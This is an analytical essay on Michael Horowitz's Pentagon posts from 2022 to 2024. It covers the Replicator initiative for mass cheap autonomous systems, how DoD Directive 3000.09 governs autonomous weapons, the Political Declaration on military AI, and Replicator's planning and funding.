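# Michael Horowitz at the Pentagon, 2022–2024, and the Replicator drone initiative

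## Horowitz's two Pentagon posts and what his offices could decide

Michael C. Horowitz is an American political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how armed forces adopt new technology. From April 2022 to August 2024 he worked at the US Defense Department, where he ran its first policy office for emerging military technology and then a larger office that absorbed it. In 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a plan to get thousands of cheap autonomous systems, such as drones, to military units within two years. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, coordinated the work.

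Horowitz's own part in Replicator is harder to determine. In *Perry World House Q&A*, an interview from the month he left the Pentagon, Horowitz (2024) named Replicator among the highlights of his service. Aiyer, the principal director of the larger office, listed it among that office's current priorities in a set of slides, *Office of Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*. But that listing doesn't show how much power the office had over Replicator. Many people were involved in the initiative, so learning from how it went requires knowing which decisions a policy official could make.

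### The two posts

Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, created the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in late 2021, and Horowitz took leave from Penn in April 2022 to become its first director. He had been running Perry World House, a Penn research centre, and had served as a fellow on the Pentagon's policy staff in 2013 (Perry World House, 2022). His portfolio covered AI, autonomy, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and directed energy (lasers and high-powered microwaves). He told a conference that May that he wanted "responsible speed" (Breaking Defense, *'Responsible speed'*, 2022), meaning that officials should think about ethics and strategic stability without letting either slow them down.

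In July 2023 the department merged his office with the Force Development Office to form Force Development and Emerging Capabilities, and Horowitz became its first head, with the rank of deputy assistant secretary. Kahl left the Pentagon the same month, according to Brookings' *Colin Kahl*. Horowitz held the bigger job for about thirteen months. DefenseScoop reported his exit in August 2024 in *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*, and Perry World House (2024) had him back as its director on 14 August. Some summaries wrongly extend his service into 2025, an error that matters because much of what happened to Replicator came after he left.

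Horowitz gave two reasons for the merger in a public interview in January 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, 2024). Much of his first office's work had turned out to be about how the future force could adopt new technologies safely, which overlapped with force development. The department also wanted the people who made policy on AI or hypersonics to work on the budget too, so that new technology would stop being a niche subject.

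The original office's mission was already to get emerging capabilities into strategy, planning guidance and budgets, according to *Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to Speed Policy Considerations of New Technologies* (Garamone, 2022), an article for the Pentagon's own news service. But the Force Development Office led Policy's side of the budget process, so before the merger Horowitz's staff presumably had to work through colleagues there. After the merger, his staff led that work themselves.

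### Who does what in the Pentagon

The Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) is the civilian headquarters above the military services. Both of Horowitz's offices were in OSD Policy, which advises on strategy and policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), OSD Policy is one of six under secretaries' offices and had 21 deputy assistant secretaries at the time. Officials of that rank do not need Senate confirmation. Horowitz reported to the Secretary through an assistant secretary (at first Mara Karlin) and an under secretary.

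Most of the work of getting a weapon to a military unit happens outside Policy. Each year Policy drafts the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document in which the Secretary sets priorities for the services' upcoming budgets. The services then write their spending plans, and officials across the headquarters argue over changes in the program and budget review. The deputy secretary manages the budget as a whole. The President then sends a request to Congress, which alone can appropriate the money. After that, the services do most of the buying, and they recruit and train the people who will use what they buy.

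Two newer bodies work alongside this structure. One, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), is responsible for speeding up the use of AI across the department. CNAS's *Algorithmic Warfare* described how it combined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Office of the Chief Data Officer and the Defense Digital Service. Horowitz told CSIS that CDAO was in charge of implementing AI, while Policy led on what the AI was for, whether it fitted the defence strategy and how it related to the rest of the government's work. He said the two worked side by side on many questions.

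Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up DIU in 2015 to bring in commercial technology. Its outgoing director, Mike Brown, complained to Breaking Defense in 2022 that the leadership did not treat the unit as a priority. By January 2024, however, it reported directly to the Secretary, and Hicks had put it in charge of Replicator.

### The office's levers

The merged office drafted the Defense Planning Guidance and oversaw the services' compliance with it, according to its official mission page, *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*. It represented Policy in the budget review, where it could recommend and push for changes to the services' budget requests. It also assessed whether the planned force could carry out the strategy, and it advised Policy's leaders on military requirements and acquisition. Aiyer also lists technology diplomacy and managing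 AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and Britain, among the office's duties.

Horowitz's two posts gave him considerable influence, but neither came with a procurement budget or the power to sign contracts. If a service did not want to pay for drones, he could argue for them in the budget review and appeal to more senior officials, but he could not buy them himself.

The planning guidance was probably Horowitz's strongest means of influence, since every service had to work from it, but it acted slowly. Austin Dahmer, nominated in 2025 to run the part of Policy that drafts the guidance, told senators in his written answers, *Advance Policy Questions for Austin Dahmer*, that it directs the development of forces over the next two to seven years. Hicks wanted Replicator's systems delivered within two years, about when the period covered by the guidance began. The guidance could therefore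 influence whether the services kept paying for such systems later, but it was a poor tool for getting the first few thousand delivered. When his interviewer at CSIS asked whether Replicator's ideas would appear in the next guidance, Horowitz pointed out that the document was classified and said only that the department would keep investing in these areas.

The office had more of a lead on AUKUS, the partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Pillar I of AUKUS is the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines, and Pillar II is joint work on advanced technology. One Pillar II project concerns the P-8, a patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. It hunts submarines using sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen underwater and radio back data. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that they had demonstrated common AI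 algorithms for processing data from each nation's sonobuoys and would deploy them on systems including the P-8 (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement*, 2023). Each country's crews could then use data from the others' sonobuoys. Horowitz still depended on people outside his office. Licence-free defence trade among the three countries, also among the results he was proudest of, required an act of Congress and a certification from the State Department.

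Little of this arrangement survives. Defense One's *Pentagon's policy shop is a 'Pigpen-like mess'* (2025) reported that a memo of October 2025 reorganised OSD Policy, and that senators complained they had heard about the changes only two days before a hearing on them. Bertuca and Maher's *Pentagon's new senior policy leadership shake-up rattles Congress* (2025) reported that the shake-up also shifted responsibility for AUKUS. The current directory, *Meet the Team*, published by the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), has an entry for strategy and force development but none for emerging capabilities. CDAO and DIU came under the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, in August 2025. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (2026) pointed out that DIU still reports to the Secretary by law, and that only Congress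 can change that.

### Adoption capacity

Horowitz arrived at the Pentagon with a theory about institutions like the Pentagon. Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, published in 2010, asked why some armed forces manage to use a new way of fighting while others fail or never try. His answer was "adoption capacity", and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Inventing or owning a technology does not win wars. A military has to absorb it.
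2. Absorbing it costs money, to buy or build the equipment. It also costs upheaval, because the military may have to change how it recruits, trains and operates.
3. A state that cannot pay looks for a substitute, such as an alliance. A state that can pay but cannot reorganise will not adopt the innovation properly either.
4. How fast an innovation spreads, and whom it helps, therefore depends on how much money and how much reorganisation it demands.

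A rich military can buy new technology, but it must also work out how to use it. Horowitz gave historical examples in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?*, a podcast interview recorded after he left office. Prussia beat France in 1870 because it had worked out how to use railways, rifles and the telegraph, none of which it had invented. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but used it as a spotter for battleships.

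The weak point of Horowitz's theory is that "organisational capital", his term for the ability to change in time, is hard to measure, unlike money. When he applied the theory to terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a proxy for its flexibility. Critics writing for H-Diplo, a scholarly forum, replied that this did not match the management research he was drawing on, and that size would be a better proxy. Their disagreement suggests that the Pentagon's flexibility would also be hard to measure.

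In January 2024 Horowitz told CSIS that the department's adoption capacity for AI and autonomy was improving, "but we have more work to do". His evidence matched the two halves of the theory, money and organisation. He pointed to the largest research and development budget in the department's history (the request for fiscal 2023 was $130.1 billion), and to the creation of CDAO, the promotion of DIU and other new offices and programmes. This shows effort, but not whether soldiers were using new systems in new ways. On that, he said only that the initiatives were starting to pay off. He was also a serving official assessing his own administration. *DOD increases AI capacity through strategy, alignment* (Clark, 2024), the Pentagon news service's write-up of the event, included his remark about paying off but omitted the one about more work.

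### Precise mass

The other idea concerns the cost of accuracy. At CSIS, Horowitz said that militaries used to think they could have either precision or mass, but that in many cases they now needed "precise mass". He gave this as one reason Hicks had picked cheap autonomous systems for Replicator's first effort. The full argument appeared only after he had left the Pentagon, in *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz 2024).

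For decades, hitting a distant target reliably took satellites or reconnaissance aircraft to find it, a bomber or submarine to carry the weapon, and a guided munition to strike it. Much of this was very expensive and required highly trained people. The United States could afford it when most rivals couldn't, so it bought small numbers of excellent systems and relied on their quality. Since then, knowledge of precision guidance has spread, manufacturing has improved, autonomy and AI have advanced, and anyone can buy access to commercial satellites. As a result, a middling state, or a militia like the Houthis in Yemen, can now field accurate weapons in large numbers.

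Horowitz's favourite example is the Red Sea, where the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at Houthi drones that cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each. Each missile therefore cost roughly 40 to 100 times as much as its target. Horowitz and Schwartz similarly argue that Russia can afford to keep launching Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine even if only 10 or 20 per cent get through.

These sums make the drone look slightly better than it is, because a $2 million missile that saves a warship is worth the money. The cost difference becomes a problem when the fighting lasts long enough to empty the magazines, and that is the kind of war with China that Horowitz has in mind. He and Schwartz argue for buying drones alongside submarines and stealth aircraft rather than in place of them, with cheap systems to overwhelm an enemy's defences and expensive ones to destroy the main target.

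*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, raises a broader objection. It denies that wars with more machines and fewer people will be cheaper, more controllable or more precise, and predicts that they will be easier to start and harder to finish. That could well be true even if Horowitz is right about prices. Cheap weapons can add up to a ruinously expensive war, and his argument about what a military needs to fight such a war doesn't address whether such wars become more likely.

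Replicator's systems are officially described as "attritable" and "autonomous". Attritable means cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it. Autonomous covers any system that can do part of its job without an operator, such as finding its way after jamming has cut the radio link. The term "autonomous weapon system" is narrower and means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that flies itself but waits for a person to choose the target does not meet that definition, so it could qualify for Replicator without needing the special approval by top officials that Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires for certain autonomous weapons.

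## The rules on autonomous weapons and military AI

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary, issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version in January 2023. In *Noteworthy*, Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, called the revision the first major update. When Horowitz left the Pentagon, DefenseScoop reported that he had played a major role in the rewrite.

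Horowitz told CSIS that revising the directive was mostly "a good governance move". The directive bans no autonomous weapons, but some Pentagon officials thought it banned some or all of them. Outside the Pentagon, people who followed the subject suspected that the department was secretly building killer robots. Horowitz also thought the old text was out of date. Commercial AI had grown rapidly, the department had written an AI strategy and created an office to carry it out, and Russia and Ukraine were jamming each other's drones, which made weapons that could work without a radio link more attractive.

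The document grew from 15 pages to 24, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The additions included the department's ethical principles for AI, a flow chart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs special approval, and a working group to support the officials who give it. The revision added no major new limits on what the military could build. Like the original, it left out cyber weapons. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

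### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it can still track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator may also select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a certain model.

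Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's three-page glossary does not include this phrase. The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could presumably satisfy it by sending a weapon into a certain area for a certain time, with a good understanding of what it will attack there. The more concrete requirements fit that reading. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy using countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise break off or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand what the weapon is doing and switch its functions on and off.

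Horowitz later said that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technologies, according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. That may explain the loose wording, but it also means nobody can say exactly when a weapon has failed the standard.

Autonomous weapons also need the senior review, unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials check the design, the test plans, the risk to people and things that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review. At the second,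 they must verify results, for example that tests have shown engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it acts in unintended ways.

Formal development begins only after the early design work, so a laboratory can experiment with autonomous weapons without senior approval. Fielding covers any weapon, including a prototype, that the department makes available for operational use. This applies however the department bought the weapon, so a programme can't avoid the second review by buying quickly.

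The military services had to send their requests to the under secretary for policy, marked for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, who in January 2023 was Horowitz. His office therefore saw each case early, but only his boss and the other senior officials could approve it.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
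- weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises and the targets are materiel (equipment, not people)
- weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, on the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The directive does not apply at all to unarmed systems, so a surveillance drone can be as autonomous as its makers like.

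In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The text doesn't define urgent need or put a time limit on the waiver. Even with a waiver, the separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

### Three cases

Suppose dozens of enemy missiles are approaching an American base too fast for people to shoot them down one by one. A defensive system selects and fires at them itself while an operator watches. This is an autonomous weapon, but it does not need senior review because it is defending an occupied base against a massed attack, its targets are missiles, and the operator can stop it. Horowitz gave CSIS much the same example. If the system could also fire back at the crews who launched the missiles, it would lose the exemption, because its targets would include people and it would no longer be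 doing local defence.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears. If an operator picks out a vehicle on the video feed and the munition then steers itself into it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. That remains true if the software highlights likely vehicles, as long as the operator makes the choice. But if the munition also has a mode in which it chooses targets itself, it needs the review, even if its crews mostly use the other mode.

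A drone that works like that munition until jamming cuts its radio link, and then looks for its own target, needs senior review both before development and before fielding. It counts as an autonomous weapon because it chooses what to attack once the link is gone. No exemption applies, since the drone is attacking rather than defending and its operator can't supervise it without the link.

When jamming cuts a drone's link, the need for the review depends on what the drone does next. A drone that carries on towards the vehicle its operator had already chosen, or flies home, is still semi-autonomous, but one that starts searching for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. A software update could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous, and the directive requires the review for any existing weapon that becomes autonomous through modification, as it does for a new one.

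The jammed drone is probably the most important of these cases for a war against a capable enemy. When Horowitz's interviewer at CSIS said that a remotely piloted weapon with a jammed link is either useless or autonomous, Horowitz replied, "Exactly." The exemptions cover defensive systems and weapons in contact with an operator, so the kind of autonomy that the war in Ukraine made attractive needs approval from the Pentagon's top officials.

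### Should the directive forbid more?

Human rights groups objected that the directive permits weapons it ought to prohibit. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) acknowledged that the department was serious about having a process, but called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* argued that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. It also noted that the United States, along with China, Russia and others, had resisted calls for a binding treaty in talks since 2014.

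Experts and advocates who liked the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense that its flow chart and working group had turned a vague review into a procedure that a programme could follow. They and the revision's critics more or less agree that it made approval easier to seek, but disagree about whether anyone should seek it.

Horowitz defended the rules to CSIS by saying that the senior review adds to the usual requirements. An autonomous weapon must still pass the same tests as any other weapon, and the military must be able to use it in accordance with the law of war. He also argued that nobody wants these systems to work more than the Pentagon does, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably is useless to a commander.

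This is a good answer to the fear of malfunctioning robots. It is a much weaker answer to the objection that a machine shouldn't choose which people to kill, because a perfectly reliable machine would still make that choice. The appeal to self-interest also has limits. A military has strong reasons to avoid weapons that hit its own troops or miss the enemy, but less incentive to avoid hitting bystanders. A commander who is losing a war may also accept a less reliable weapon, and the waiver exists for such emergencies.

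It is hard to tell from outside how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described months of questions to the Pentagon about how it was carrying out the reviews. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive and to which weapons. Horowitz called getting so many senior officials to approve a weapon twice "a huge bureaucratic lift". That sounds plausible, but the public record isn't enough to confirm that the review is demanding.

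A newer criticism, made in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), is that officials still apply the definition to the drone or munition, while more of the decision is moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the paper, want the definition to cover any such software that can select and engage targets by itself. They also want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, so they aren't trying to slow things down.

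Even their definition might not cover software that only recommends targets to people. That gap matters because US forces used AI models to help identify targets in the 2026 war with Iran. NOTUS reported that this use came under scrutiny after the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military facility. If a person approves each target, the weapon that hits it can be semi-autonomous, or not autonomous at all, and the directive then requires no senior review. Its safeguards focus on whether a human chose the target, although bad information can lead a human to choose the wrong one.

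### The Political Declaration

In February 2023, a few weeks after the revised directive, the United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a meeting in The Hague. The United States endorsed the rules for its own forces and invited other states to do the same. Horowitz told CSIS that the commitments included following international humanitarian law, testing systems appropriately, and other "good governance mechanisms" that Pentagon policy sets out in more detail. The declaration is not legally binding, so a state that ignores it risks only embarrassment.

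Support for the declaration grew quickly. By January 2024 Horowitz counted 51 endorsing states, including the United States, and he was pleased that they weren't only "the usual suspects". The number had reached 58 by 27 November 2024, according to Krueger's (2025) profile of Horowitz in the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, Penn's alumni magazine. The endorsers included Ukraine, Israel, Britain and Germany, but not China or Russia. Horowitz said he hoped every country would join, since nobody benefits from military systems that behave unpredictably. Without China and Russia, the declaration mostly coordinates America's friends and doesn't constrain the two militaries that most worry the Pentagon.

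Krueger wrote in a profile of Horowitz that he was the declaration's author. Horowitz described it to CSIS as a collaboration across the US government, and his interviewer named the State Department as a partner. Both accounts could be true, because one person can draft a text that many offices then negotiate. But the profile is imprecise about Horowitz's career, giving him a title for early 2023 that he didn't receive until that July. When quoted in the profile, Horowitz claims only that an article he wrote with a former Penn undergraduate was one of the declaration's sources. It seems safe to say that he helped shape the declaration, but less safe to call him its author.

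In a separate commitment in 2022, the United States required human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The requirement appeared in its Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out nuclear policy, and Britain and France joined the United States in a similar public statement that year. Horowitz explained the policy at CSIS and invited the other nuclear powers to match it, but there is no evidence that he originated it.

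### The rules in 2026

The United States appears not to have withdrawn from the declaration after the change of administration. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* still listed it, together with the directive, among the documents that set out the department's ethical principles and international commitments. The listing doesn't show whether anyone was still recruiting new members.

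The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the senior review as a current requirement, but on 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives mixed guidance on the new version. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

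In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might endanger American troops. He warned that an accident with a hastily fielded weapon could make the United States lose access to bases abroad, and that an adversary might try to cause such an accident for that reason.

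A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text doesn't require that, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human intervention. Horowitz had set out to clear up this kind of confusion, which persisted three years later.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the rewrite, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could help by putting into law the central role of humans in decisions about force. The June order showed that an administration can rewrite a Pentagon directive at will, which it can't do with a statute.

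The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft along those lines on 10 June, as part of its annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the 2023 review process into law and prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also tries to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work against realistic opponents, though the department's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

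The House committee's version is less detailed and would require the Pentagon to update the directive itself, considering many of the same issues. In its July/August issue, the Arms Control Association said it was uncertain whether the new rules would win final passage.

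## How Replicator was planned and launched, and what Horowitz's office did

*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), written by Replicator's founders, gives the fullest account of how the initiative began and describes the planning almost month by month. Hicks led Replicator as deputy secretary, and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter, suggested its name. They sat in meetings that no reporter attended, but they have a reputation to defend and rely partly on memory and private notes. Some of their dates are also unreliable. They put the first meeting of Replicator's steering group in September 2025, eight months after Hicks left office, when they plainly mean September 2023. They are also off by a year on the date of a speech she gave in August 2024.

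By their account, Hicks wanted to close the gap between a working prototype and mass production, one of several gaps that Pentagon officials call "valleys of death". She had already spent two years trying to remove obstacles to innovation across the department, and her colleagues had counted more than 40. In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, her senior adviser for innovation, proposed something narrower. Senior leaders would pick one kind of equipment and deliver it quickly, and that success would win people over to wider change. An earlier scheme, in which top officials cleared obstacles for selected programmes, had saved two to four years on average, according to Hicks and Sherman. Hicks and Shanaberger called the new plan the "Trojan Horse", and later just "The Thing".

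Hicks quickly settled on uncrewed systems, which she thought the services had neglected for decades. She had watched the Navy plan a carrier-based drone for spying and strikes, then turn it into a refuelling tanker. INDOPACOM, the command responsible for the Pacific, also wanted cheap autonomous systems, which topped the list it gave DIU. Hicks saw the five-year plan starting with the fiscal 2025 budget as the administration's last big chance to invest in autonomy, and she expected Congress to fund it only if the technology looked ready.

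### Why thousands of cheap systems

Hicks announced Replicator at a defence industry conference on 28 August 2023. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes her as saying the purpose was to overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass. More ships. More missiles. More people."

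The Congressional Research Service explains the military reasoning behind Replicator. A force that relies on a few expensive ships and aircraft loses a great deal each time the enemy hits one. If commanders spread the same combat power over many small systems, each loss matters less and the enemy has far more targets to find. The enemy may also have to fire an interceptor that costs more than the drone it destroys. The US Navy has faced this problem in the Red Sea, and Replicator could create it for China. This cost imbalance is the core of Horowitz's argument for precise mass. Like Horowitz, officials said the cheap systems would supplement the expensive ones.

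In a second speech, on 6 September, Hicks described what the systems might do. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) lists her examples, many of them unarmed, including solar-powered sensor pods at sea, ground vehicles carrying supplies, and satellites launched "scores at a time".

Her second aim was to give the department a repeatable way to field equipment quickly. Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the drones only the "first instantiation" of Replicator, according to Defense Daily's *Grady*. Horowitz told CSIS that the initiative was "about a process as much as anything else".

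The first aim had a fairly clear test. In November 2023 Hicks told reporters to look for whether the department fielded thousands of systems in 18 to 24 months, according to the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*. The second aim is much harder to judge, because Replicator had no procurement programme of its own. It sped up or enlarged the services' existing programmes and left alone any that were going well, so an exact count of deliveries wouldn't show how many of those systems the services would have bought anyway.

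### Horowitz's part in the planning

Before Hicks committed publicly, she had a small group check whether the plan was workable. The plan needed enough systems that were ready or nearly ready, a legal way to pay for them, a method of oversight and a communications strategy. Shanaberger had consulted Horowitz from early on, along with officials from the Navy and Air Force departments and advisers to Grady. Hicks and Sherman call these people "autonomy evangelists".

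They say Horowitz's input was "especially influential" on technical feasibility, meaning whether the department could reach an ambitious goal within 24 months. His staff could see established programmes, prototypes and work on making different systems operate together across the services. He had also been arguing for this kind of weapon for years.

The group was to make only a first-order check of whether the beginnings of the needed equipment were already in the department's current budget or its fiscal 2024 proposal. It concluded that they were, and that the technology could be mature enough within two years. Hicks and Sherman say this analysis was instrumental in producing the phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains".

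Horowitz therefore deserves some of the credit for the target, or the blame if it was unrealistic. How much is unclear because Hicks and Sherman don't separate his analysis from the rest of the group's or say whether he proposed a number. They have reason to be generous to a former colleague, but their description is probably about right because it is specific and matches what his office was good at.

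The group also did not settle whether factories could build the systems in time. Officials studied contractors' production lines and likely unit costs that autumn, after Hicks had announced the goal and while they were choosing what to buy. She had set the goal first to force the department to act, so the public promise was based on a fairly rough estimate.

### From the launch to the first deliveries

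Hicks kept the subject of the first effort quiet until the last moment. The services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands had agreed to a charter for a new steering group, which would tackle one operational gap at a time over 18 months. The charter did not mention drones or the name Replicator. Her staff sent the final speech to the service secretaries' offices only the evening before she gave it.

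Hicks did this to stop anyone from delaying or weakening the plan, and when people in the Pentagon complained, she took the friction as a sign of the culture she was trying to change. She may have been partly right, but the services had a fair claim to be consulted because they would have to buy the drones and train people to use them. Hicks seems to have seen some merit in this argument, because she and Grady involved the services heavily in choosing the subject of Replicator 2.

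Hicks and Grady co-chaired the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which met every quarter starting in late September 2023. Doug Beck, the director of DIU, ran a working group that met about once a month in between. Hicks called DIU the "engine room". Its staff brought together the people whose approval a system needed and took unresolved disputes to Hicks and Grady. The services nominated systems, Hicks made the selections, and the services ran the purchases.

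Much of the time Replicator saved came from running approvals in parallel. Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military service each confirm in turn that a system meets an agreed need, and a memo can wait for weeks at each office. Identifying needs and picking systems this way can take one to two years. For Replicator, officials from all three decided together on one secure call, while other staff looked for money and existing contracts they could use.

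Buying weapons while still developing them has a bad history, since a military can end up paying for hardware before its design works. Hicks said Replicator was different because it scaled up work already under way. That defence is reasonable for a drone already in production, but less convincing for the software needed to make many different drones work together, which was still in development.

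On 21 November Hicks told reporters that she would choose the first systems within about three weeks. She approved them shortly before Christmas, roughly on schedule, and sent some other nominations back for more work. The public heard nothing specific until 6 May 2024. A bureaucratic oversight caused part of the delay. DIU had no authority to classify information, so another office had to write Replicator's secrecy rules. Officials also wanted to check suppliers' cybersecurity before naming them.

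The May announcement named only one system, the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by AeroVironment. According to the announcement, the first batch included uncrewed boats, drones and counter-drone systems. Later that month, Hicks said the first deliveries had reached military units, about nine months after Replicator's launch. That was quick by Pentagon standards, although she didn't say how many systems had arrived.

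Horowitz described his office's role during this period to CSIS in January 2024. He said Policy checked that the selected systems fitted the National Defense Strategy, which treats China as the main military challenge. It also drew on its work in budgeting and planning to help identify key capabilities, "under the leadership of DIU". This role was advisory, and neither Horowitz nor Hicks and Sherman, who don't mention him in their account of carrying out the plan, say his office chose a particular drone or found the money. His influence on Replicator was probably greatest in the summer of 2023, before most of the Pentagon knew it existed.

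### The money

Hicks promised in September 2023 not to ask for new money in fiscal 2024, which was about to begin. The following March, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (Robertson, 2024) reported the first official cost estimate, $1 billion split evenly between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025.

The first half was harder because the Pentagon had sent Congress its 2024 budget request months before the launch. Hicks's team planned to use money already in the selected programmes and to fill gaps by reprogramming, or moving appropriated money from one purpose to another. Congress then passed the 2024 budget almost six months late.

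The Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million reprogramming request and says the department "additionally" secured $200 million in 2024 appropriations. It also lists a $500 million request for 2025. The first two figures may not be separate sums, even though they add up to exactly the $500 million planned for 2024.

Hicks and Sherman give a different account, in which the Pentagon asked in early 2024 to move money out of accounts that were spending slowly. Senate appropriators then cancelled the money in those accounts and appropriated it again for Replicator in the 2024 defence bill, without waiting for all four committees to review the request. If this is right, the $200 million and the $300 million are at least partly the same money, and adding them would count some of it twice. Comptroller Mike McCord's remarks to reporters that March support this account. According to Robertson,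 he described an appropriation as the main plan and reprogramming as the backup.

The bill gave the amount only as "more than" $200 million, and Hicks and Sherman say the real total was larger. Congress and the Pentagon had agreed to keep the details secret so that China couldn't work out which systems the department was buying. The 2024 total may well have reached $500 million, including the selected programmes' own budgets, but there is no way to confirm this from the published numbers.

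The secrecy also confused people inside the Pentagon. Robertson reported that the Navy's deputy for budget told journalists several times that the service's 2025 request included money for Replicator. Days later, a spokesman said the deputy had mixed it up with money for other projects.

Another figure in Hicks and Sherman's paper is misleading. They quote Hicks as putting Replicator's cost at "about 0.5 percent of the Defense budget", but in the Department of Defense transcript she said "something like less than 0.5 percent". Half a percent of the 2024 defence request, which was $842 billion according to Edwards (2023), is $4.2 billion. Replicator's $500 million a year was about 0.06 percent of the request.

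The exact number of systems is classified. If the $1 billion budget bought 2,000 systems, the average cost would be $500,000 each, and if it bought 5,000, the average would be $200,000. Both figures fit Hicks's statement that she had in mind unit costs in the tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, not millions. These averages are only illustrative, because some of the money went to software and testing, and a small drone costs far less than an uncrewed boat.

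Even a $200,000 drone would cost at least four times the estimated price of the Houthi drones that Horowitz often cites. Shooting it down with a $2 million interceptor would still cost the enemy ten times what the drone cost to build, but the ratio falls to four for a $500,000 drone. An enemy with cheaper defenses, such as guns or jamming, could erase the advantage.

### Did Replicator's weapons need senior review?

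Hicks said Replicator and autonomous weapons were "not synonymous", DefenseScoop reported in October 2023. She was right under the directive's definitions, since a Replicator system could be unarmed or leave the choice of target to its operator. Even the Switchblade 600 would need no senior review if it had no mode for choosing its own targets. News coverage still often treated Replicator as a plan for autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's headline did.

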